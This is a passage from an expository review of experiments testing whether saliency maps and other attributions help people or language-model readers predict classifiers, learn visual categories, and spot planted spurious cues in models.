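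For each review, participants guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident or changed its answer. They had to preserve the experience the guest described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but couldn't invent rude staff. The classifier's answer and confidence updated as they typed, and so did the word highlighting that some groups saw in the training rounds. The test rounds had no highlighting, but everyone could still edit and watch the confidence change.

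None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. With the logistic regression, participants who saw the true weight of every word correctly guessed 54.5% of its answers, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no weights. These weights describe the model exactly, so inaccurate highlighting can't explain the failure.

The editing task showed clearer differences. The table gives the results for BERT, with about 25 people in each group.

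| Shown in training, besides the answer and confidence | Correct guesses | Answers changed in the test | Average drop in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlighting | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients highlighting | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlighting from a linear copy of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlighting and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

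Integrated Gradients helped people only while they could see its highlighting. In the training rounds, their edits changed 23.6% of BERT's answers, compared with 15.0% for the group without highlighting, but this advantage disappeared in the test. LIME didn't help in either phase. People paid attention to its highlighting, making 67% of their first word replacements in the top fifth of highlighted words, but edits to these words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words other methods highlighted.

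A description of the model's overall behavior did help people. Arora and colleagues ran BERT on another 13,700 hotel reviews and trained a linear model to copy its answers, which it matched 88% of the time. They listed the 20 words with the largest weights for "genuine" and the 20 for "fake", and showed this list to one group of participants during their training. That group later changed two and a half times as many of BERT's answers as the comparison group. Highlighting from the linear model seemed to help somewhat without the list, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance.

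An ordinary saliency map explains one answer, so to learn a general rule, a reader has to compare many maps and remember which words recur. Readers given the list of cue words didn't have to do this, and about one edit in five used a word from the list.

Even so, people with the list guessed BERT's answers no better than people without it. Arora and colleagues suggest that participants learned some of the associations but not how the model combines them. Knowing that one word pushes towards "fake" can be enough to change an answer, but predicting the answer requires weighing that word against everything else in the review.

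### Models as students

People can study a few dozen examples before they tire, but researchers can train a second model on thousands. This model serves as a simulated reader, learning to predict the first model's answers with or without attributions. Pruthi and colleagues call the model being explained the teacher and the one learning to predict it the student. They measure the value of attributions by how much the student's accuracy improves over learning from the answers alone.

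The teacher was a BERT classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. For each training review, the student received the teacher's answer and marks on the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest. Training either penalised the student for paying attention to other words or required it to predict the marked words as well as the answer. The test reviews had no marks.

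Pruthi and colleagues also ran a small test with 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each person saw 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlighted words, then predicted the teacher's answers for 20 more reviews without highlighting. The table shows their results beside those of a BERT student that learned from 2,000 reviews in the first way. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the teacher had mislabelled half the reviews shown to people.

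| Marked words | Student model | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | Not tested |
| Random words | 92.4% | 75.0% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 68.0% |
| Gradient × input | 92.2% | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6% | Not tested |
| Attention weights | 95.2% | 69.0% |
| A code for the answer | 88.3% | Not tested |

The last row checks for leakage, where the positions of the marks give away the answer. The student had no marks in the test, so this code only interfered with its learning.

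Attention weights helped the student most, and they ranked first or close to it with other kinds of student. But people who saw them did worse than people who saw random highlighting. With about ten people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant (p = .14 for attention against random), so the experiment found no definite help or harm from the maps. The comparison group saw a placebo map, so the study can't show how people would have done with the answers alone.

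Random marks sometimes helped the students too. An older type of network that learned from 4,000 reviews in the second way agreed with the teacher on 71.1% of new reviews without marks, 75.8% with random marks and 78.8% with Integrated Gradients. More than half of the gain from Integrated Gradients therefore did not depend on which words it chose, so experiments with simulated readers need a control with random marks as much as experiments with people do.

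The benefit also shrank as the student saw more answers. In a task where models found the answer to a question in a passage, explanations from the teacher raised the student's score by 7.9 points after 250 examples and 2.9 after 4,000, and made no difference after 16,000. For these students, the explanations mostly reduced the number of examples they needed. Even 250 examples is far more than most experiments give people.

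LIME's ranking depended heavily on the test. It ranked first among the tested methods on two faithfulness scores that measure how the teacher's output changes when words are removed, but it was among the least useful to students. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME learns from texts with missing words, similar to those used to compute the scores.

### Language models as readers

A large language model can act as a simulated reader without special training. It reads a few examples in its prompt and predicts the next answer, much like a person in an experiment. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to automatically test explanations of two small language models of that year. GPT-4 predicts the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about matters such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions.

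They avoided questions with a correct answer, because if a model usually gets its sums right, a good mathematician can predict its answers without knowing how it works. They also built the questions from templates with interchangeable phrases and used some phrases only in the test, so GPT-4 had to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar cases.

For each test question, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the model's probability of answering "yes" to each. The control condition included no explanations, so it was answer-only. In the other conditions, each of the ten examples also came with an explanation, but the test question did not. For attention and Integrated Gradients, the explanation was a list of the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

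The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability $y$ and the predicted probability $\tilde{y}$:

$$D = y\ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the error is 0.09, close to the averages in the experiment.

| Shown with the ten examples | First model | Second model |
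|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Answers and attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Answers and Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Neither attribution method improved GPT-4's predictions on average, and neither did the models' own written explanations or examples of similar questions with different answers.

GPT-4 can use a good explanation, at least of a simple model. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with a simple formula they knew. Without an explanation, GPT-4's error was 0.54. A vague but true description of the formula lowered it to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. The lists of tokens may have failed to help because they contained too little information, or lost too much of it by leaving out how the words fitted together.

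Ten people also made predictions for five of the twelve topics, using the same examples. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either. On hiring decisions, highlighting seemed to help people but not GPT-4, which was already very accurate there without it. GPT-4 was almost always the better predictor, so it had less room to improve. Mills and colleagues warn that their test is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one.

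Attributions did better in a test by Hong and Roth. They explained three language models' answers to questions about a passage, using a method that alters parts of the passage and tracks how the answer changes. They then named the most important part in a sentence built from a fixed template. When that part was a whole sentence, GPT-5-mini's rate of exactly predicting the model's answer to another question was 10 to 17 percentage points higher than without an explanation. When it was a single word or short phrase, the change was between −1 and +1 points.

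The wording also mattered, as the gain was only about 2 points after another language model rewrote the selected evidence in more fluent prose. Hong and Roth also trained student models, as Pruthi and colleagues had done, but the same attributions that helped the first kind of simulated reader didn't help these students.

### Predicting the model by doing its task

A language model can also score well without learning anything about the model it is supposed to predict. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the answers of classifiers that sorted texts such as film reviews, news stories and short biographies. In one condition, they gave the language model only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with none of the classifier's answers. It still predicted more than 70% of those answers correctly on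 several datasets.

Half the test items were ones that the classifier had labelled wrongly, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Even if it matched all of the classifier's correct answers, a score of 70% requires it to match 40% of the errors too:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The simulated readers apparently had trouble with the same texts as the classifier. A balanced test prevents people from succeeding by knowing the right answer, but a reader that happens to make the same mistakes as the classifier can still succeed.

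Adding LIME scores to the classifier's answers produced only small gains, and most predictions stayed the same whatever the prompt contained. Poché and colleagues think that the readers mainly solved the task themselves and ignored the explanations. Explicitly telling one reader to imitate the classifier generally made that reader's predictions worse. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the reader's own judgement was less reliable. These results fit their account but don't prove it, because the explanations may have added little information to the answers.

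One remedy is to replace the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the reader has to learn from the examples and explanations which class is which. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that linked "Class 0" to a word such as "surgeon" and contained nothing about how the classifier works. It beat every real explanation of the same type. They recommend including such a fake in any test with hidden names.

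Their four readers were fairly small (up to 15 billion parameters) and answered without reasoning step by step, so larger models may behave differently. But more capable models could also find it easier to do the task directly. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that models' written explanations of their own answers helped a weaker language model about twice as much as a stronger one.

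### From simulated readers to people

If attributions help a simulated reader more than answers alone and more than random marks do, they contain information that this reader could use. A person might still not notice, remember or apply it. If the attributions don't help, the result is also hard to interpret, because the simulated reader may already have known what a person could have learned from them.

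For a researcher who only wants to rank several explanations, a simulated reader doesn't need to match people's scores, as long as it puts the explanations in the same order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees this. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the simulated reader's score differs from it. The order of two explanations is safe if

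$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people score 72% with a saliency map and 70% without one, while a language model simulating them scores 95% and 96%. The model's score is 23 points too high with the map and 26 points too high without it. Because this 3-point difference in error is larger than the 2-point difference between the human scores, the model gets the order wrong. Simulated readers are therefore least reliable when the true difference is small, as it often is between saliency maps and answers alone.

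Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with people in five earlier studies and found broadly similar rankings. Only one comparison tested saliency maps separately, and it concerned decisions, not predictions of a model's answers. In the human study used for that comparison, by Valerie Chen and others, people judged incomes most accurately with a model's advice and similar examples, less accurately with no advice, and least accurately with advice and a saliency map.

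The comparison group here had neither the advice nor the map, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both. Even if a language model reproduced the human ranking perfectly, we couldn't tell how much the map contributed.

Only four of the 14 models reproduced the order of the three conditions exactly. Nine swapped one neighbouring pair, and a random order would do at least that well half the time. Kenny and colleagues also tried a text version of the task, in which the models named people's occupations from short biographies. The models were so accurate without advice that explanations could help little, and the researchers left this version out of their main results.

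A simulated reader can also be worse than people at using an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained three types of standard machine-learning model on the same ten cases their participants studied. Without charts, two of the three predicted the explained model better than people did, but with the two-directional bars, all three did worse than people. The researchers suspect that ten cases were too few for these models to learn to add up the bars, which people did easily.

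Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a simulated reader from the strategies that students had described while thinking aloud, with limits on memory and attention. Its average accuracy across the different charts had a correlation of 0.99 with people's, but the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers. In simulations with up to nine columns, a model became harder to predict from its answers as the table grew, and bar charts of importance reduced this loss. The researchers present this result as a hypothesis to test on people.

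## Experiments on teaching people a visual skill

A saliency map can also help someone learn the task itself. Suppose two beginners are learning to tell two kinds of warbler apart. Both guess the species in each of a series of photographs and then find out the correct answer, but one also sees a map of the region that a classifier relies on to recognise the species. Later, both name the birds in new photographs without help.

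These experiments are the most direct comparison between revealing answers and explaining them. Both beginners learn the correct label, but only one also sees a map. The test includes neither maps nor advice from the model, so nobody can read the answer from a map or score well by copying the model. Beginners also can't rely much on what they already know, unlike people guessing how a classifier will label a wolf.

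But the test measures knowledge of the task more than knowledge of the model. It scores people against the true labels, whereas people in the leaf experiment saw the classifier's answers and learned its rule. A map that misrepresented the classifier would still teach well if it covered the right part of the bird. The map doesn't need to come from a classifier at all. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which highlighting the informative regions of an image helped novices classify it. A gain in these experiments is therefore only indirect evidence that maps help people understand a model.

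### Butterflies, retinas and Chinese characters

Mac Aodha and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each group had about 40 people for each task. They guessed the class of 20 images, with feedback after each guess, and then classified 20 new images without feedback.

After each guess, the answer-only groups saw the correct label. The map groups also saw a display that switched between the image and its map every half second. The maps came from Class Activation Mapping, a method closely related to Grad-CAM, and always explained the score of the correct class, even if the classifier would have predicted another.

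The groups also differed in how the researchers picked the 20 teaching images. Some people saw a random selection. For others, an existing algorithm called STRICT chose images by simulating a learner, who follows one of 100 possible rules and switches to another when the rule gives a wrong label. Each labelled image makes the rules that get it wrong less likely. If $h(x)$ is a rule's score for the image, positive for one class and negative for the other, and $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1, STRICT multiplies the weight of a wrong rule by

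$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, h(x)\, y}}$$

The researchers set $\alpha = 0.5$, so a rule that is wrong with a score of 2 keeps 27% of its weight. At each step, STRICT adds the image that most reduces the simulated learner's expected error.

STRICT tends to select atypical images, so Mac Aodha and colleagues developed a variant, EXPLAIN, that gives more weight to images that resemble others of their class and to images with clear maps, in which most scores are close to 0 or 1.

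| Teaching images | Feedback | Butterflies | Retinas | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct label | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random | Correct label and map | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Chosen by STRICT | Correct label | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Chosen by EXPLAIN | Correct label and map | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| (Guessing) | | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The first two rows show the effect of the map alone, because both groups saw randomly selected images. Maps raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for butterflies, 11.5 for retinas and 11.9 for characters. The researchers report no significance tests. In later experiments of the same kind, the standard deviation between learners was usually around 20 points, which would make the difference between two groups of 40 uncertain by about 9 points. So the gains for retinas and characters are probably real, but the gain for butterflies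 could easily be due to chance.

The retina scans suited the maps well. They are all aligned the same way and have no distracting background, so the maps could pick out the signs of each disease. This fits Müller's suggestion that maps may help with such tasks when the classes differ in features that are confined to one place and easy to see, but not obvious to someone who doesn't know where to look.

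Choosing better images helped about as much as maps did with the retinas. STRICT's selection raised accuracy by 13.6 points without maps. People who saw both maps and EXPLAIN's selection scored 21.3 points higher than people who saw random images with labels, but it's unclear exactly how much of that gain came from each, because no group saw EXPLAIN's images without maps.

With the characters, EXPLAIN's selection cancelled the benefit of the maps. Its fourth image showed the same character as the third in very different handwriting, and most people got it wrong. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence, so one confusing image could affect them all, while people with random images each had their own sequence. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance, rated the clarity of the maps by hand and reran both algorithms. With the new selections, people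 who saw EXPLAIN's images and maps reached 65.4%, and those who saw STRICT's images with only labels reached 53.1%.

### A second bird for comparison

A learner who has confused an auklet with a cormorant needs to know how those two birds differ, which a map for the correct class doesn't show. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore developed a contrastive explanation that shows a photograph of each species with a box around one region. If the boxed region in the first photograph looked like the one in the second, the classifier would lean towards the second species.

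To find the boxes, a program divides the network's internal representation of each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. It tries replacing each cell of the first photograph with each cell of the second, 2,401 swaps in all, and keeps the swap that most raises the classifier's probability for the second species.

Twenty-six graduate students who studied machine learning took part in the teaching experiment. In each session they learned two species from 9 photographs and then classified 5 new ones from memory. The average student did 6.2 sessions, at just under four minutes each. During the lesson, everyone could see an example photograph of each species. Feedback appeared only after a wrong guess, and its content depended on the group:

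| Feedback after a wrong guess | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The guess was wrong | 71.09% |
| The guess was wrong, and a Grad-CAM map | 74.29% |
| The guess was wrong, and a contrastive explanation | 78.77% |

With only two species to choose from, "wrong" also reveals the correct label, so the first row is an answer-only condition.

No reported difference was significant at the usual 95% level. The contrastive explanation beat answer-only feedback with 87% confidence and the Grad-CAM map with 51% confidence. Goyal and colleagues report no test of Grad-CAM against answer-only feedback, and Grad-CAM's lead over it was the smallest lead, at 3.2 points, or about one extra correct answer in six sessions. The design gave the maps little chance to help, since a student who guessed 6 of the 9 photographs correctly saw explanations for only the other three.

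In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning did five sessions each. Their accuracy was 61.7% with answer-only feedback and 72.4% with contrastive explanations. No group saw ordinary saliency maps (Grad-CAM), so we can't tell whether those would have helped these beginners more than they helped the students.

The boxes in the contrastive explanations lay on the bird 97% of the time, but they marked the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. In one example, the program suggested replacing a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) tested whether such mismatches affect learning by using contrastive explanations of differing quality to teach Mechanical Turk workers to tell bird species apart. People learned better when the two regions showed the same body part, such as the beak.

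### Highlighting only what differs

In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) cite the experiment by Goyal and colleagues as showing that contrastive feedback is "much more effective" than telling people whether they were right. This overstates the result, which was at 87% confidence. They also criticize the experiment's design because the boxes left the rest of each photograph visible, so people could have learned from something outside the boxes.

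Their own method computes a contrastive map for class A against class B. In close-up photographs of similar species, both ordinary maps often cover most of the bird, so SCOUT combines them with a third map:

$$d = a_A \cdot (\max a_B - a_B) \cdot a_s$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the ordinary maps for the two classes, and $a_s$ is a map for the classifier's confidence. Suppose the highest value in the map for B is 1. If the breast scores 0.9 for both species and 0.5 for confidence, its new score is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. If the throat scores 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.9 for confidence, its new score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. The breast, which was the brightest part of the ordinary map for A, almost disappears in the new map.

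Wang and Vasconcelos taught people to tell the Kentucky warbler from the hooded warbler. In a first test, everyone answered "Don't know" for all 20 photographs. They then studied 10 pairs of birds and took a second test of 20 photographs without help. While studying, one group saw each photograph with the distinguishing regions lit up and the rest darkened. This group scored 95% on the second test, compared with 77% for people who had studied the whole photographs and 60% for people who had seen randomly chosen regions lit up.

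The fair comparison is with the group that saw whole photographs, which gives a gain of 18 points. The gain over the group that saw random regions was 35 points, but the darkening hid most of the bird and probably made learning harder for that group. An 18-point gain is still large, but the paper's account of the experiment gives neither the number of learners nor a significance test. The experiment also covered only one pair of species and had no group that saw ordinary saliency maps.

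### Better explanations or better examples?

In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* (2021), Wang and Vasconcelos later combined their explanations with a better way of choosing the teaching images. They aimed to train online workers to label images that would otherwise need an expert.

They started from MaxGrad, an algorithm that uses a neural network as a stand-in for the student. At each step, it finds the image on which the network does worst, adds it to the lesson and retrains the network on the whole lesson. Their new version, CMaxGrad, scores each image by averaging the network's error on the whole image and its error on only the region that the explanation would highlight. It also chooses the second image for the explanation, from the class that the network confused with the correct one.

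Groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers studied 20 images of the butterflies or characters that Mac Aodha and colleagues had used, then classified 20 new ones. After a wrong guess, they saw the correct label and a contrastive explanation of the difference from the class they had chosen. The supplement by Wang and Vasconcelos (2021) adds groups who saw the same kind of explanation with images chosen at random or by MaxGrad. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the images:

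| Teaching images | Feedback | Butterflies | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct label | 65.2% | 47.1% |
| Random | Correct label and contrastive explanation | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| Chosen by MaxGrad | Correct label | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Chosen by MaxGrad | Correct label and contrastive explanation | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| Chosen by CMaxGrad | Correct label and contrastive explanation | 84.1% | 84.6% |

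With random images, the explanations added 9.4 points for butterflies and 24.1 for characters. With MaxGrad's images, they added only 2.7 and 1.9. Replacing random images with MaxGrad's, without explanations, added 15.1 and 34.8 points, so people learned more from well-chosen images with labels alone than from random images with explanations.

Well-chosen images may help people in some of the same ways as a map. Wang and Vasconcelos noticed that their algorithms often picked images of animals in unusual poses, partly hidden or camouflaged, and suggest that such images force people to attend to the features that define the class. If so, a map showing those features would add less. Similarly, in the text experiments, explanations helped simulated readers less as the number of examples grew.

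Wang and Vasconcelos call the improvement from their explanations significant, but report no statistical test. CMaxGrad beat MaxGrad with labels alone by 3.8 points for butterflies and 2.7 for characters. If each group had 40 people, differences of up to about 8 points could arise by chance, given how much learners varied.

The random images with labels are also a weak baseline, because their two figures come from a study Mac Aodha and colleagues had published three years earlier. The gains of 9.4 and 24.1 points therefore come from comparing different workers using different interfaces. For example, people in the earlier study never saw a second image from the class they had wrongly chosen.

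Some indirect evidence suggests that the explanations still helped when the images were well chosen. In a further experiment, workers taught by either algorithm labelled several hundred photographs of gulls and more than a thousand of butterflies, and the researchers trained new classifiers on these labels. The classifiers trained on labels from CMaxGrad's workers were right on 77.5% of butterflies and 60.2% of gulls, compared with 74.7% and 56.3% for MaxGrad's. But the two algorithms also chose different teaching images, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

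### Ordinary maps and contrastive explanations

The next table collects the gains over correct labels alone, in percentage points, leaving out the lessons with specially chosen images.

| Task | Ordinary map | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of birds, machine-learning students | +3.2 | +7.7 |
| Pairs of birds, other beginners | Not tested | +10.7 |
| Two warblers | Not tested | +18 |
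| Butterflies | +2.1 | +9.4 |
| Chinese characters | +11.9 | +24.1 |
| Retinas | +11.5 | Not tested |

Wherever both kinds of explanation have a figure, people gained at least twice as much from the contrastive kind. But only Goyal and colleagues tested both in the same experiment, and the difference they found could easily be due to chance. For butterflies and characters, the two columns come from different studies that share a baseline.

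Besides a better map, contrastive feedback also shows a photograph of the species that the learner wrongly chose. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the program picked a photograph in which the bird had a similar pose. Comparing the two birds might teach people something even without the boxes. The warbler experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, because the comparison group also studied pairs of birds, with nothing highlighted, and still finished 18 points behind.

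In all the experiments with a labels-only group, the test came straight after the lesson. Beginners who had just seen a map highlighting a warbler's throat would probably still remember to look there a few minutes later. It would take a delayed test to find out whether they would remember a month later, or whether people who had worked out the difference for themselves would remember it better.

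## Experiments on finding faults in a model

Saliency maps are most likely to help more than answers alone when a model gives the right answers for a wrong reason. For example, a classifier might identify wolves by the snow they stand on. If every wolf in the available photographs stands on snow, only the location of the evidence the classifier uses can reveal the fault. Most other faults also make some of the answers look wrong. To test whether people notice faults, researchers have planted them in models and asked people to judge the models. These experiments date from 2016 to 2022, and most used image classifiers of that time.

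### Wolves on snow

The wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture had snow or a light background.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but it had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions again.

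| | Answers only | Answers and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it after seeing the maps, too many to be chance. But the same students judged the model both times, and no comparison group looked again without maps. A second look alone might have helped, because the model's two wrong answers already pointed to the snow. Asking the question again right after showing students highlighted snow also hints at the expected reply. Colin and colleagues' later version of the task avoided this problem by using separate groups, and maps still helped people predict the classifier's answers.

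Ribeiro and colleagues also used a fault they had found rather than planted, in classifiers that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One classifier relied on clues such as author names. It got 94.0% of new posts from the same source right, but only 57.3% of websites on the same two subjects. A second classifier, trained without many of these clues, got 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the websites right. Anyone going by the first test would have picked the worse classifier. Mechanical Turk workers who saw the most important words for each classifier's answers were good at picking the better one, especially when a program chose posts that together covered many of the important words. No group saw only the posts and answers.

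### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared a spurious cue with other faults. Their 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a classifier's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether it was ready to sell. One classifier was sound, and the testers also saw four faulty cases:

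- **Spurious cue.** In the training photographs, each breed had its own background. For example, every beagle was in a canyon.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers had shuffled the training labels at random.
- **Re-initialised weights.** Random numbers had replaced the weights of the last layer.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The sound classifier had to label breeds it had never learned.

The table shows median ratings for three of the classifiers.

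| Maps | Sound | Spurious cue | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The testers clearly rejected the classifier with wrong labels and the cases with re-initialised weights and unfamiliar breeds, mainly because of the labels they saw. A person who knows dogs can tell without a saliency map that "beagle" is the wrong label for a pug.

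Testers were less sure about the spurious cue. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the labels probably looked right. Most testers said the maps had not highlighted the part they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Integrated Gradients didn't help. Testers who saw its maps rated the faulty classifier higher on average (3.05) than the sound one (2.81).

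With SmoothGrad, the averages were 1.98 and 3.77, a large difference in the right direction. But all the testers saw maps, so we don't know how many would have become suspicious just from noticing that every beagle was in a canyon.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps by computer, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In one test, they flipped 10% of the training labels in a classifier of birds and dogs. The map for a mislabelled photograph scored between 0.73 and 0.99 against the map from a classifier trained with the correct label, so people could hardly have spotted the wrong label from the map. Unfamiliar inputs were also hard to recognise from the maps. When a classifier of handwritten digits received a picture of clothing, its gradient map looked much like the map from a classifier trained on clothing (0.70), although the two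 maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects the snow knows what to look for in a map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that suspicion. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class always carried a planted cue: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a classifier had learned the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the proportion of these images that moved to the cue's class $c$:

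$$P(\text{answer with cue} = c \mid \text{answer without cue} \neq c)$$

They called a classifier faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The comparison group saw only the classifier's answers. Besides maps, the experiment tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and a display of the training images that had influenced an answer most. These are the median ratings:

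| Shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer and SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer and TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer and training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning, because none led them to clearly reject the faulty classifier. People who saw maps gave it a median rating of 3, which is neutral and would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. But people who saw only its answers gave it a 4, and both groups gave the sound classifier a 4, so the maps seem to have helped a little. The warning didn't make the maps more useful, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier.

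The researchers also measured how closely maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. In each cell, the first number is for a classifier that used the tag, and the second is for one that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
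| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

For the dogs, the two numbers are almost the same, so a highlighted tag is little evidence that the classifier used it. A developer could waste days removing a cue that the classifier had ignored. The difference is clearer for the hand X-rays. With the blurred background, the methods mostly failed to highlight the cue even when the classifier relied on it, scoring 0.13 to 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

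A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag and a developer inspects maps for 20 of them, chosen at random. The probability that none of the 20 has a tag is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. In that case, the maps could show no sign of a problem even if the classifier relied on the tag whenever it appeared.

The maps of untagged images might still look odd in some way. Other researchers have looked for such signs by comparing a suspect model with normal ones, which a developer with only one model can't do. *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) found that the methods it tested struggled to detect abnormal behaviour, while *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

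Adebayo and colleagues recommend using maps to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible cue, by checking images that contain the cue. But someone who suspects the tag can also test for it without a map, by pasting it onto other images as the researchers did. Maps would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that they help with this is weak.

### Picture or caption?

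People can misjudge how much a model relies on a cue even when the cue is visible in every image. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network and was always a random word for another. The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture.

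Fifty Mechanical Turk workers looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for four captioned photographs at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For photographs of cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but workers thought that one relied more on the caption and saw no clear difference for the other.

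No group saw the model's answers alone, but a score only 2 points above guessing leaves little room for a benefit from the maps. The choice of method also mattered, because whenever one method's maps led workers to the right conclusion, the other's did not.

### How developers use maps

Developers who use saliency maps in their work still value them. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2023) reports interviews with five developers, all of whom had used maps to spot a model relying on the wrong part of an image. The study recruited people who already used such explanations, so these five were probably more enthusiastic than most developers.

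Even they had doubts. One called judging a model by selected maps "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether a few bad maps showed a real pattern or just noise. Another had seen maps that were "totally unreasonable" but gave him no idea how to fix the model. A third didn't have time to look at every map and usually checked only classes with poor accuracy. Checking only those classes would miss cases where the model relies on a spurious cue but still answers correctly, which is the fault maps should be most useful for finding.

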